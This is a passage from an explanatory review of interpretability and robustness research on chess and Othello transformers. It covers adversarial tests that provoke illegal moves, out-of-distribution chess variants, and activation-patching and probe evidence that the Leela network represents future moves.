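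They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, on six collections of games. Three collections consisted of random games, with 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games respectively. The other three consisted respectively of 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Karvonen had used the last two collections.

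Ordinary accuracy reveals little, as two of these networks show. On unseen games from their own collections, the network trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86 per cent of the time, and the one trained on 16 million human games 99.85 per cent. The table shows how often each failed during games continued from 1,000 different openings. The openings in the first two columns came from the network's own training games. In the last column, both sides had already made 30 random legal moves.

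| How White chose its moves | Random-game network | Human-game network | Human-game network, random openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97% | 38–39% | 86% |
| To mislead the board probe | 54% | 6% | 25% |
| Least probable legal move | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Most probable legal move | 17% | 29% | 35% |

The human-game network looks much sounder than the other network until the openings become unfamiliar. Under the most aggressive attack, its failure rate rose to 67 per cent after 10 random moves by each side, 79 per cent after 20 and 86 per cent after 30. Its failure rate against a random opponent also rose, from 11 to 50 per cent, so much of the problem comes from the unfamiliar positions rather than the attacker's skill.

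Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on good games concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves, which draws play back towards familiar positions. Game length probably also contributes, since a network that wins quickly has fewer opportunities to make an illegal move. Against a random opponent, the human-game network's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening on average, compared with 107 for the random-game network.

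The failure rates also include games in which the network wrongly predicted that play was over. For the random-game network under the strongest attack, these errors were slightly more common than illegal moves. For the human-game network, they caused most of the failures when White played the most probable moves. About 70 per cent of that network's training games ended early by resignation or agreed draw, usually just after a serious mistake, so predicting an early end may be a reasonable forecast of what people do. Balogh and Jelasity count it as a rule violation, which seems harsh for this network. Across the 24 networks, however, most failures were illegal moves.

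More training data reliably helped. The network trained on 500,000 high-quality games failed against a random opponent 82 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the one trained on 16 million human games. This suggests that the championship Othello network may have failed partly because of the number of its training games, as well as their style.

Half of the networks learned to predict all the legal moves at each step, while the others learned to predict the move that was played. For the 10 million random games, predicting all the legal moves increased the average number of moves under the strongest attack from about 52 to 81.

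However, many networks broke down abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks lack an abstract board that is independent of the game's length. A simpler possible explanation is that the networks used the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate signal for each position in a sequence, and the signals for later positions had received no training. Networks built on the Llama design, which encodes position differently, could still produce legal moves beyond that point, but less reliably.

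### A correct board and an illegal move

The attack on the board probe was surprisingly weak. It made the probe's board less accurate, but for many networks it caused fewer illegal moves than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity also trained half of the networks to predict both the board and the moves, hoping that better tracking would reduce illegal moves, but this made almost no difference.

For the human-game network with this extra training, the probe read almost every square correctly in ordinary games. Of the illegal moves that the attack on the probe did provoke, only 2 per cent would have been legal on the board the probe read. The last layer contained the information needed to reject the others, but the network still played them.

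Balogh and Jelasity show that a network can have a correct, readable board at the end of its computation and still make an illegal move. They also conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in choosing moves, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They read the board only from the last layer, whose activations go straight to the output, so they could not tell whether earlier layers had used a board to choose the move. In Othello-GPT, editing the board worked best when the edits began in the middle layers. Balogh and Jelasity also didn't edit the board directly.

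### Chess networks that read the board

A network that receives the current position as input has no history to track. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained such a network, with 270 million parameters, on about 526 million positions and the move Stockfish preferred in each. They first removed from the training data every position that could arise only after a pawn had been promoted to another piece, such as those with three white queens. They then tested the network on such positions and on even stranger ones, and allowed it to choose illegal moves.

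| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Familiar positions and puzzles | 100% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% |
| Two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour | 97.6% |
| More pieces of one type than a player starts with | 97.2% |
| Starting positions from Chess960 | 96.45% |
| Kings, 2 to 4 rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% |

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The network also played complete games of it, in which 99.36 per cent of its moves were legal, compared with 99.92 per cent in standard chess. The Chess960 figure is higher than the one for the starting positions partly because Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so the network did not play the least familiar part of each game. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black must capture them all, 95.96 per cent of its moves were legal.

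The rules the network learned carried over to unfamiliar games better than its strategy did. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde it came last, against versions of a related engine that can play the variant.

In the puzzles with unfamiliar pieces, the network made only four illegal moves. All four involved a pinned piece, which can't leave its square without exposing its own king to attack. In one, the black queen would have given checkmate if it had been free to move. The test included 342 positions with a pin, so the network usually handled pins correctly.

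Mészáros and colleagues see the high rates of legal moves as evidence that the network combines general rules in new ways. But a bag of heuristics could produce much the same results if each heuristic were local enough. For example, a knight's moves depend on where it stands and which squares its own side occupies, and a rule for this works equally well on a board with 15 knights. Pins are harder because the legality of a move can depend on a king and an enemy piece on the far side of the board. The four errors occur where local rules would be most likely to fail, but four cases are far too few to decide between the two explanations.

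Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, shows how much performance on chess problems can depend on the training positions. His 25-million-parameter network, KinGPT, also takes the current position as input. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves in 98.5 per cent of positions in a test of checkmate puzzles and correct moves in 82 per cent. A 3-billion-parameter chess language model made correct moves in only 28 per cent. Tang therefore argues that high puzzle scores are weak evidence of understanding the game.

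Another version of KinGPT, trained on positions from complete games played by Stockfish, made legal moves in only 28.3 per cent of the same test positions. Tang attributes this mainly to the kind of positions in its training data. But this version was trained on only 54,681 different positions, about 244 times fewer than the puzzle version, and must have gone through each one thousands of times. It could have memorised them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount.

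### Why the results differ

The studies count errors differently, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether board-game networks learn the rules. Balogh and Jelasity report the share of games with a failure, while Mészáros and colleagues report the share of moves that are legal. The network that reads the board makes legal moves 95.96 per cent of the time in Horde, but it is less robust there than this figure makes it seem. If errors were independent and the network made 40 moves in a game, it would make at least one illegal move in about 81 per cent of Horde games, compared with about 23 per cent of Chess960 games and 3 per cent of standard chess games.

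| Network | Input | Training data | Unfamiliar test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Moves | Random games | Forced detours | Nearly perfect games |
| Othello-GPT | Moves | Championship games | Forced detours | Immediate failure |
| Chess | Moves | 10 million random games | Strongest attack | Fails in 97% of games |
| Chess | Moves | 16 million human games | Strongest attack, random openings | Fails in 67–86% of games |
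| Chess | Board | 526 million positions | Chess960 and Horde | 0.6% and 4% of moves illegal |

The input format probably explains some of the differences, since a network that is given the board doesn't have to keep track of it. The format is unlikely to explain all of them. Balogh and Jelasity sorted their networks' errors into types. Two of these, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly point to a mistaken board. The most common errors were of other types, such as choosing a piece that couldn't move or jumping over another piece, which can come from either a mistaken board or poor knowledge of the rules. The errors with pinned pieces belong to the same general type as choosing a piece that can't move, and the network that made them was given the whole board.

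The effect of training data is harder to explain, because training on random games seems to have helped in Othello and hurt in chess. In Othello, the network trained on random games coped with detours and the one trained on expert games didn't. In chess, playing the least probable legal moves made the random-game network fail in 52 per cent of games and the human-game network in only 7 per cent. The human-game network was trained on more games, and its own games were shorter. Ten million random games may also be too few for chess, where random play can lead to far more positions than in Othello.

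The tests also differ in strength. Nobody searched for positions that would defeat the network of Mészáros and colleagues, and none of these studies applied the strongest attack from chess to Othello-GPT. The attack would be easy to adapt. Othello-GPT's top choice is occasionally illegal even in random games, and an opponent who controlled every second move could steer play towards the positions where that happens.

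## Evidence that Leela represents its own future moves

Leela cannot play an illegal move, because its output head rules out every illegal move before converting scores into probabilities. Jenner and colleagues argue that in some positions Leela finds good moves partly by representing the moves it will play later. Their main example is a knight sacrifice on g6, which works only because a rook can give checkmate on h4 once Black's pawn has taken the knight.

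### A network trained on the results of search

Leela's developers trained T82, the version studied, to match the results of Monte Carlo tree searches by an earlier Leela network. Each search examined many possible future positions, but T82 has to approximate the result in one pass over the current board.

This kind of training rewards look-ahead, but it would also reward recognising the kinds of position where search tends to lead to a sacrifice. The training method alone therefore doesn't show which one Leela learned. Even without search, a bot using a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess, well below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

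Leela receives the board as 12 grids of 8×8 squares, one for each type of piece on each side. The grids distinguish the player to move from the opponent, instead of White from Black, so Leela starts with the kind of relative labels that Othello-GPT had to learn. The input for each square also encodes which squares some piece could reach from it in one move.

Each square then has its own residual stream of 768 numbers, which the 15 layers update in turn. With 24 attention heads in each layer, Leela has 360 in all, while its MLPs are only a third of the usual size for a network of this width. Its attention also includes an unusual extra term, called smolgen. The score for how strongly square $i$ attends to square $j$ is

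$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + g_{ij},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are query and key vectors of length $d$ (32 in Leela), and a small network computes $g_{ij}$ from the whole board. The extra term makes it harder to explain why a head attends where it does. Jenner and colleagues left that question aside and studied where the attention goes.

At the end, the output head computes two vectors for each square, one for moves that start there and one for moves that land there. The logit for a move from square $a$ to square $b$ is their dot product:

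$$\text{logit}(a \to b) = u_a \cdot v_b.$$

Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the middle layers might also store information about a future move on the squares involved in it.

The researchers changed T82 in one way, by training it further to ignore past positions, which it normally receives along with the current one. They did this because altering the past positions sometimes changed its output a lot, for reasons they could not identify. The further training left the network as strong as before.

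Leela's developers have since built better networks. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) rates a later transformer, BT4, 270 Elo points above their best convolutional network when neither uses search. A player with that advantage would expect to score about 83 per cent. A further redesign, *Chessformer*, added more than 100 Elo points to the engine. The experiments below tested T82, and their results may not fully carry over to these networks.

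### Puzzles that a weak network fails

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. In each one, a single move keeps the player's advantage, and the puzzle lists the principal variation that follows. Many of these puzzles are easy to solve from familiar patterns, so they removed the easy ones using a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than Leela.

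| Condition for keeping a puzzle | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Little Demon 2 gives each of the player's moves at most 10% | The moves are hard to find |
| Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | Leela solves the puzzle |
| Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | The reply is predictable |

The first two conditions cover each of the player's moves in the principal variation. In the running example, Leela must prefer the knight move in the starting position and the rook move when given the later position as a separate input. The third condition matters because the player's next move usually depends on the reply. If Black had two good replies, there might be no single third move to look for inside the network.

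About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, passed the filter. Jenner writes in a post about the study that the team's early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy, with often small effects, and that discarding the puzzles the weak network could solve immediately made the results cleaner. The team chose the exact thresholds by looking at puzzles, not by checking which thresholds gave the largest effects. Filtering is a sensible way to find out whether Leela ever looks ahead, but the effect sizes come from positions selected to make look-ahead likely.

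### Changing one detail of the board

For activation patching, a useful alteration to the board makes the best move fail for a reason that becomes clear only later in the line. To find one, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates for each position. Each candidate added a pawn, removed a pawn or moved one other piece to an empty square. They kept those that met three conditions:

- Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10 per cent.
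- Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2, equivalent to a drop from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.
- Leela's estimate of the player's winning chances, minus its estimate of the losing chances, rose by no more than 0.1.

The second condition excludes obvious changes, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands. The third excludes boards on which the original move is still good but a better one has appeared, such as capturing an undefended queen. From the remaining candidates, the researchers picked the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least. The output of a network that relied on the same shallow heuristics would hardly change either.

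In the running example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8. A pawn on h6 would block the rook's check, so the sacrifice would lose a knight without compensation.

### The square where the rook lands

The researchers patched each square in each layer separately, and the most important square changed with depth:

| Part of the network | Most important square | In the example |
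|---|---|---|
| Early layers | The altered square | h6 |
| Middle layers | The target of the third move | h4 |
| Late layers | The target of the first move | g6 |

The early and late results follow from how the network works. The two input boards differ only at h6, and the output score of the knight move depends directly on g6, but nothing in the architecture makes h4 important.

In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. If $p$ is the probability of the move before an intervention and $r$ is the fall in log odds, the new probability is

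$$p' = \frac{p e^{-r}}{1 - p + p e^{-r}}.$$

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55.

| Probability before patching | After patching the third move's target | After patching the strongest other square |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 37% |
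| 70% | 26% | 57% |
| 90% | 58% | 84% |

This comparison is strict because the researchers picked the strongest of 61 squares after seeing the results, whereas the puzzle fixed the third move's target in advance. The comparison makes it unlikely that h4 matters only because it is generally useful.

The design of the altered board also suggests what h4 stores, because patching can reveal only information that differs between the two boards. A pawn on h6 would not stop the rook from reaching h4, but it would stop the rook from giving checkmate there. The relevant information on h4 therefore probably concerns what the rook would achieve, not just whether it could get there. The effect could also arise because h4 is on the same column as the pawn, but h5 and h7 are on that column too. If the effect came only from sharing a line with the altered square, other squares should often have mattered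 as much as the third move's target.

### A head that carries information back

If h4 holds information about the rook move, that information has to reach g6 before it can affect the knight move's score. Jenner and colleagues looked for an attention head that transfers it. They patched the output of each of the 360 heads separately, and one head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. (The name means head 12 in layer 12. The layers run from 0 to 14.)

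Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's, which in the example means from h4 to g6. The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time" because it goes from a later move's square to an earlier move's, although it all happens within a single pass.

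They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights in each pass (360 heads with 4,096 each), so such a large effect from removing one is striking.

The position of L12H12 in the network is also consistent with this. The third move's target square is most important around layers 10 and 11, just before this head, and the first move's target square becomes most important after layer 12.

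But in most puzzles, removing the weight had an effect of less than 1.5. L12H12 therefore can't be the only way information about the third move affects the first, and Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads play a similar role. They also repeated the experiments using Leela's estimated chance of winning instead of the probability of the best move. The results were similar, except that another head, L14H3, was also very important. This is a useful check but not independent evidence, because the two outputs share nearly all their computation.

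### Heads that follow the pieces

A program that looks ahead must work out what a piece would do after it has moved, and Leela has attention heads that could help with this. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns in random positions and found 22 heads that focus on squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow a bishop's lines and 29 that follow a rook's. These 78 heads, which they call piece-movement heads, make up a little over a fifth of the network's total. The researchers saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces and suspect that Leela handles queens mainly by combining its rook and bishop heads.

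In the running example, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack, including h8, where the black king stands. To test for this, the researchers zeroed every weight that carries information out of the third move's target square in the heads that match the piece making that move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square (d4 in the example) intact, so that Leela could still consider the rook move itself but not its consequences.

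The test included only puzzles with a principal variation of more than three moves, where the third move has consequences still to work out. The running example illustrates the method but would have been excluded, because it ends in checkmate on the third move. In 60 per cent of the puzzles tested, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Ablating the heads for other types of piece, or connections from a random square, had little effect.

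This effect is much more widespread than that of the single weight in L12H12, and the controls show that it is fairly specific. If the ablation caused general damage to the target square, ablating heads for the wrong piece would also have produced the effect. Leela seems to depend on information about what a particular type of piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

It is less clear that the heads exist for this purpose. They probably also serve simpler functions, such as finding which squares a piece attacks on the current board. Leela may use the same mechanism for both, which would be an efficient way to look ahead.

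### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching shows that the third move's target square matters, but it doesn't show that Leela's activations identify the move. To test whether they do, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modeled on how L12H12 computes attention. Let $h_y$ be the activation of square $y$ after a given layer, and let $t_1$ and $t_3$ be the target squares of the first and third moves. The probe works in two steps.

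First, it takes the target of the first move from Leela's output and gives every square on the board a probability of being the target of the third:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ and the bias $c$ are learned. $U$ and $V$ each reduce an activation from 768 numbers to 32, the same size as Leela's query and key vectors. The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two activations when the other is held fixed.

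In the second step, it uses the predicted target to find the square $s_3$ that the piece comes from, with a separate set of learned weights:

$$\Pr(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U'^{\top} V' h_{t_3} + c'\right).$$

In the example, the probe starts from g6, should pick out h4, and should then trace the rook back to d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12. They describe this as the accuracy for the third move, although their graph covers only the target square. The same kind of probe reached 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights.

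The random network shows that the probe can't work out the answer from scattered information about the pieces, but it is a weaker control for other shortcuts. Once the first move is known, some third moves may be easy to guess from common tactical themes. A better baseline would be a modest classifier trained on the board and the first move without access to Leela. Garg's work on Othello-GPT used a baseline of this kind, which left less of the probes' accuracy to explain.

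Another risk is that the probe detects something other than a future move. The third move may already be legal in the starting position, and Leela has to score every legal move, so the probe could succeed in some puzzles by finding a strong alternative to the first move. The patching results are evidence against this being the full explanation. If h4 held information about the rook move only as a rival to the knight move, damaging that information should not have made the knight move less likely.

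In an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024, *38.3*), Jenner said he would be quite worried about drawing conclusions about Leela's mechanism from the probe alone. The probe is plainly about future moves, but it shows only a correlation. The interventions show what Leela's output depends on, but connecting them with look-ahead takes some interpretation. Together they make a stronger case than either does alone, because each covers the other's main weakness.

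### Sacrifices and other puzzles

In 83 per cent of the puzzles that passed the filters, the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47 per cent in the original collection. These are mostly sacrifices like the one on g6, where the opponent takes the piece that has just moved. The effects are generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the remaining 17 per cent (about 3,800 puzzles).

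In most of the experiments, the results differ only in degree, but head L12H12 is an exception. When the first two moves land on different squares, removing the weight from the third target to the first has a smaller effect than removing the other 4,095 weights, which is the opposite of the main result. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different function in these positions.

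*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted the puzzles into finer categories. In puzzles with a three-move principal variation, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds of the best move by 0.73 on average when only the first two moves landed on the same square. When all three moves landed on the same square, two other heads mattered more, and when all three landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 was also more important in puzzles that ended in checkmate. The running example is a sacrifice that leads to checkmate, the type of puzzle where the evidence is strongest.

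Leela could still be looking ahead in the other puzzles through a less concentrated mechanism. If several heads contribute, patching them one at a time will miss most of their combined effect. But the evidence for a specific mechanism comes mainly from sacrifices, so readers who see only the average results could easily overestimate how general it is.

Jenner told Filan that some of the filtered puzzles show no effect, but that where effects appear they tend to be large, often reducing a probability of 50 or 60 per cent to about 10 per cent. The team examined some of the puzzles without an effect and found a plausible reason for each, though Jenner accepted that these explanations might not convince other people.

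### The opponent's missing reply

In the example, the rook can give checkmate only after Black's pawn has taken the knight and opened the column in front of Black's king. A full account of look-ahead should include this reply, but patching the second move's target square had no comparable effect. Cruz confirmed this for puzzles in which the reply lands on a square of its own. His probes could still recover some information about the opponent's moves from the network.

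Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, since the filters kept only puzzles in which the weak network could predict it. Or removing the opponent's best reply may not make Leela rate the first move lower. If Leela did not account for Black taking the knight, it might rate the knight move even higher.

The method could also be responsible. Black's natural reply to the sacrifice is probably the same on the altered and original boards. If Leela represents that reply the same way on both, replacing one activation with the other will change nothing, however much Leela depends on that representation. A better test would use altered boards on which the opponent's best reply changes. Jenner mentions in his post that one head seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team did not test this systematically.

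The evidence so far suggests that Leela represents the player's own next move. It doesn't show that Leela represents the whole sequence of moves or the resulting board.

### Ordinary positions and unsolved puzzles

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In the discussion under his post, Jenner said that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from making very good decisions in ordinary positions. His best guess, he told Filan, is that some look-ahead always happens but often has little influence because simpler heuristics already determine the move.

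The study also excludes puzzles that Leela fails, because when Leela chooses the wrong move, researchers don't know which line to look for. A puzzle has one correct continuation but many incorrect ones. The study therefore can't show how often Leela looks ahead and still chooses the wrong move.

The most important missing experiment would change Leela's representation of a future move instead of damaging it. With Othello-GPT, researchers could edit the network's internal board and predict which legal moves it would then choose. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often made its play worse, but that random changes did similar harm. The team had not shown that adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different, predictable move. The claim that Leela uses future moves therefore rests on less direct causal evidence than the claim that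 Othello-GPT uses an internal board.

### Could a learned pattern do the same?

One commenter on Jenner's post argued that none of these experiments could distinguish look-ahead from what he called multi-move pattern recognition. On this view, Leela has learned from many games that a knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h column. Early in training, it would sometimes recommend the sacrifice when it didn't work, but it would later learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

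A network with such a pattern would need information about h4 to choose the knight move. Damaging h4 would lower the probability of that move, and a head might well carry the information from h4 to g6. The commenter argued that any network that solves these puzzles must have this information somewhere, so finding it is weak evidence of how the network obtained it.

Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead are two ends of a continuous range. A network could learn the sacrifice for these exact squares, or use the same mechanism for the mirror image, with the king on a8. More generally, it could learn that the pawn on h7 doesn't really protect g6 when the king is on h8, because the pawn is in effect pinned, since moving it opens the column. This would also help with captures on g6 by other pieces. Further steps like this eventually lead to a general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere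 in the middle, and thought that the attention heads in particular showed mechanisms, shared across many different positions, for considering future moves.

This is a good answer to the narrowest version of the objection, that Leela stores each tactic separately. If it did, there would be no obvious reason for one head to link the first and third moves wherever they fall on the board, or for the same rook heads to matter across puzzles with different rook moves. If Leela computes what a rook would do on h4 and uses the result to choose the knight move, it is looking ahead in the sense that it uses a representation of a possible future move, even if it learned to do so from thousands of similar sacrifices.

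The commenter also had a stronger version of the argument. He accepted that Leela has general circuits for facts such as which squares a bishop can reach, but imagined that no training game had ever shown a piece blocking this kind of checkmate. A network that relied on patterns might then compute that the bishop on d2 can reach h6 and still recommend the sacrifice, because it had never learned to connect the bishop's move with the checkmate. A network that followed the line move by move would reach the position after the rook move, find the bishop's reply and reject the sacrifice.

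He proposed a test based on this difference. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, but exclude one tactical theme from the checkmate training. A network that looked ahead could still find those checkmates by following its own predicted moves, whereas one that relied on patterns would miss them. Jenner expected success on a very narrow theme. He was much less sure about a broad one, such as all checkmates along the back row, but thought it plausible if the two predictions were very simple outputs of one shared network. If he is right, success on a narrow theme would prove little. Success on the commenter's bishop example would be stronger evidence of look-ahead, because the network would have to combine familiar facts in a line of play absent from its training. Jenner and colleagues did not control Leela's training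 data, so their experiments can't show whether it would pass.

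## How far Leela looks ahead and whether this is search

Jenner and colleagues' experiments suggest that Leela represents its own next move and uses it to choose the present one. The claims that Leela follows longer lines of play, compares several of them, or searches a tree of possibilities are separate, and each is stronger than the one before and needs more evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
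|---|---|
| Leela represents one future move | A probe that reads the move, and an intervention that shows the present choice depends on it |
| Leela follows a line | The same for later moves, and signs that it works out each move from the ones before |
| Leela compares several lines | Two or more lines represented at once, and a choice that depends on which is better |
| Leela searches a tree | Branches for the opponent's different replies too, with values passed back from the end of each branch to the first move |

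Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines, which they say one might call search. A traditional chess program does considerably more. In its simplest form, it examines every legal move to a fixed depth $d$. Let $V_0(s)$ be a quick estimate of how good position $s$ is for the player to move, and let $s_a$ be the position after move $a$. Then

$$V_d(s) = \max_a \left[-V_{d-1}(s_a)\right].$$

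The minus sign accounts for the change of player, since a position that is good for one side is bad for the other. The program therefore assumes that the opponent will always play the most damaging reply.

Leela almost certainly can't look ahead along every legal move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) puts the average number of legal moves at roughly 30, which gives 30³ = 27,000 lines of three moves and about 22 billion lines of seven. Leela has 15 layers, and its 64 residual streams together hold 49,152 numbers at any layer, fewer than two for each three-move line. But a selective search would need much less computation. Following only the two most promising moves at each turn gives eight lines of three moves and 128 lines of seven, so Leela's size is an argument only against exhaustive search.

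### Sorting puzzles by where the pieces land

Cruz studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues, but sorted the puzzles by the target squares of the moves in the principal variation. The first move's target is square 1, and each new square gets the next number. In the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4, so the puzzle belongs to set 112. In set 123, the three moves land on three different squares. In set 122, the player uses their second turn to capture the piece the opponent has just moved. An M before the label means the line ends in checkmate, so the knight sacrifice is also in M112.

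Longer lines have longer labels, such as 11234. Cruz used the original study's puzzles for lines of three and five moves, and collected about 2,200 more with lines of exactly seven. Seven-move puzzles are rare, so he loosened the filters for them. The weak network could give the correct first move a probability of up to 20 per cent, and Leela had to find only the first three moves. He analysed every set of at least 50 puzzles.

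### The fifth and seventh moves

The fifth and seventh moves are the player's own third and fourth turns. In most five-move sets, patching the fifth move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move. The size of the effect depended on how the last three moves were related:

| Last three moves | What happens | Example | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
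| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The third move follows the same order, with the strongest effect in set 112 and the weakest in set 122. The order holds only partly for the seventh move, where recaptures still have the weakest effect but the other two types are about equal.

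The probes also became less accurate for later moves. In set 1123456, accuracy for the seventh move was low, only slightly better than for a network with random weights. Patching the seventh move's square also had a small effect, and Cruz concludes that this move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. His abstract describes the range as "up to seven moves ahead", although the seventh move comes six moves after the first. The loosened filters may make the limit look closer than it is. They didn't require Leela to find the fifth and seventh moves even when it reached those positions, so Leela may not have played some of the probe's target moves.

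These results show that Leela has some information about later moves in the line and that its first move depends on this information, but not that Leela works out the fifth move from the third and fourth. In set 12345, the probes could read both the player's moves and the opponent's replies, but the fourth move, an opponent's reply, was harder to read than the fifth. If Leela worked through the line in order, it would need the fourth move before it could choose the fifth. Leela might store replies in a form that suits the probe less well, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that it plays the line out step by step.

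Head L12H12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first's. In sets 11223 and 11234, it also carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's, and in 11223 and 12223, from the fifth to the third. L12H12 can't carry the same information from the fifth to the third and then on to the first, because a head acts on all the squares at once and only once in each pass. A head in a later layer would have to carry it on to the first, which would resemble a program passing a result back through the line one turn at a time, but Cruz did not trace a head that does this.

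A more direct test would be to change Leela's representation of the third move and check whether the probe's prediction of the fifth move changes to match.

### One procedure or several

L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela has learned general mechanisms that it can apply at different points in a line. The result does count against the idea that the head stores separate rules for each future turn.

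L12H12 matters most in set 112, while no single head matters much in sets 122 and 123. A general procedure for working through lines would have no obvious reason to depend on where the opponent's reply lands. Another head, L12H17, has little effect in three-move puzzles, but in some five-move puzzles it carries information from the third move's square to the first's, particularly when the fifth move returns to the first move's square. Unlike L12H12, it matters more when the line doesn't end in checkmate.

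Chess programs also treat captures and checks specially, usually by following them further than quiet moves, but they use the same code to play out every line. In Leela, different parts of the network seem to handle different types of tactic. This looks more like several tactical procedures that share some components, such as the heads that follow each piece's movements, than like one general procedure.

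The evidence for several procedures also has weaknesses. Sets 122 and 123 might depend on a general mechanism that patching single heads would miss, with L12H12 adding a shortcut for sacrifices. Cruz drew his rules about L12H12 from the same results he uses to support them, and sets 12334 and 12344 don't fit those rules. Testing the rules on new puzzles would show how much of the pattern is real.

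### Two candidate lines

To find out whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. In each line, it then had to give one reply and one follow-up a probability of at least 70 per cent each. One of the lines had to be the principal variation, which couldn't end in checkmate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions.

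Cruz required the altered board for each puzzle to spoil both lines, so that patching would not favour one from the start. He then patched one square at a time. Patching the target square of one line's first move consistently made the other line's first move more likely, and patching the target square of one line's third move often did the same. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. He reports results for groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

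This is good evidence that Leela represents future moves from two lines at once, but weaker evidence that it compares them. Leela's probabilities must sum to one, so anything that makes one move less likely makes others more likely. Suppose Leela gives moves A and B 45 per cent each and all other moves 10 per cent. If an intervention lowers B's logit by 1 and changes nothing else, A's probability rises to 63 per cent. Leela could therefore score each line independently, and the comparison would happen only when the softmax converted the scores into probabilities.

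That account fits Cruz's finding that L12H12 carries information within each of the two lines but little between them. It also fits *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which found largely parallel pathways for candidate moves in a newer Leela network. Measuring the raw logit of the undamaged move would show whether anything more happens before the softmax.

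Jenner described a test to Filan that avoids this problem because it uses Leela's estimate of who is winning. The team set up a few positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. The estimate stayed high when they intervened on one of the moves, but when they intervened on both, it no longer appeared to indicate a win. Jenner thought this suggested a logical "or" or a maximum, which a search program uses to choose among its own moves.

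However, a simple sum can produce the same result. Suppose the log odds of winning are −1 without either checkmate, and each checkmate adds 4. Leela's estimated chance of winning would be 99.9 per cent with both, 95 per cent with one and 27 per cent with neither. The team never published the test, because they could not reliably find many suitable positions automatically.

Jenner also told Filan that the evidence doesn't distinguish between two ways of looking ahead. Leela might start from an attractive future move, such as a checkmate, and look for a way to prepare it. Or it might start from its possible first moves and evaluate each one by its best follow-up. Only the second resembles the search in a standard chess program.

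### The case against learned search

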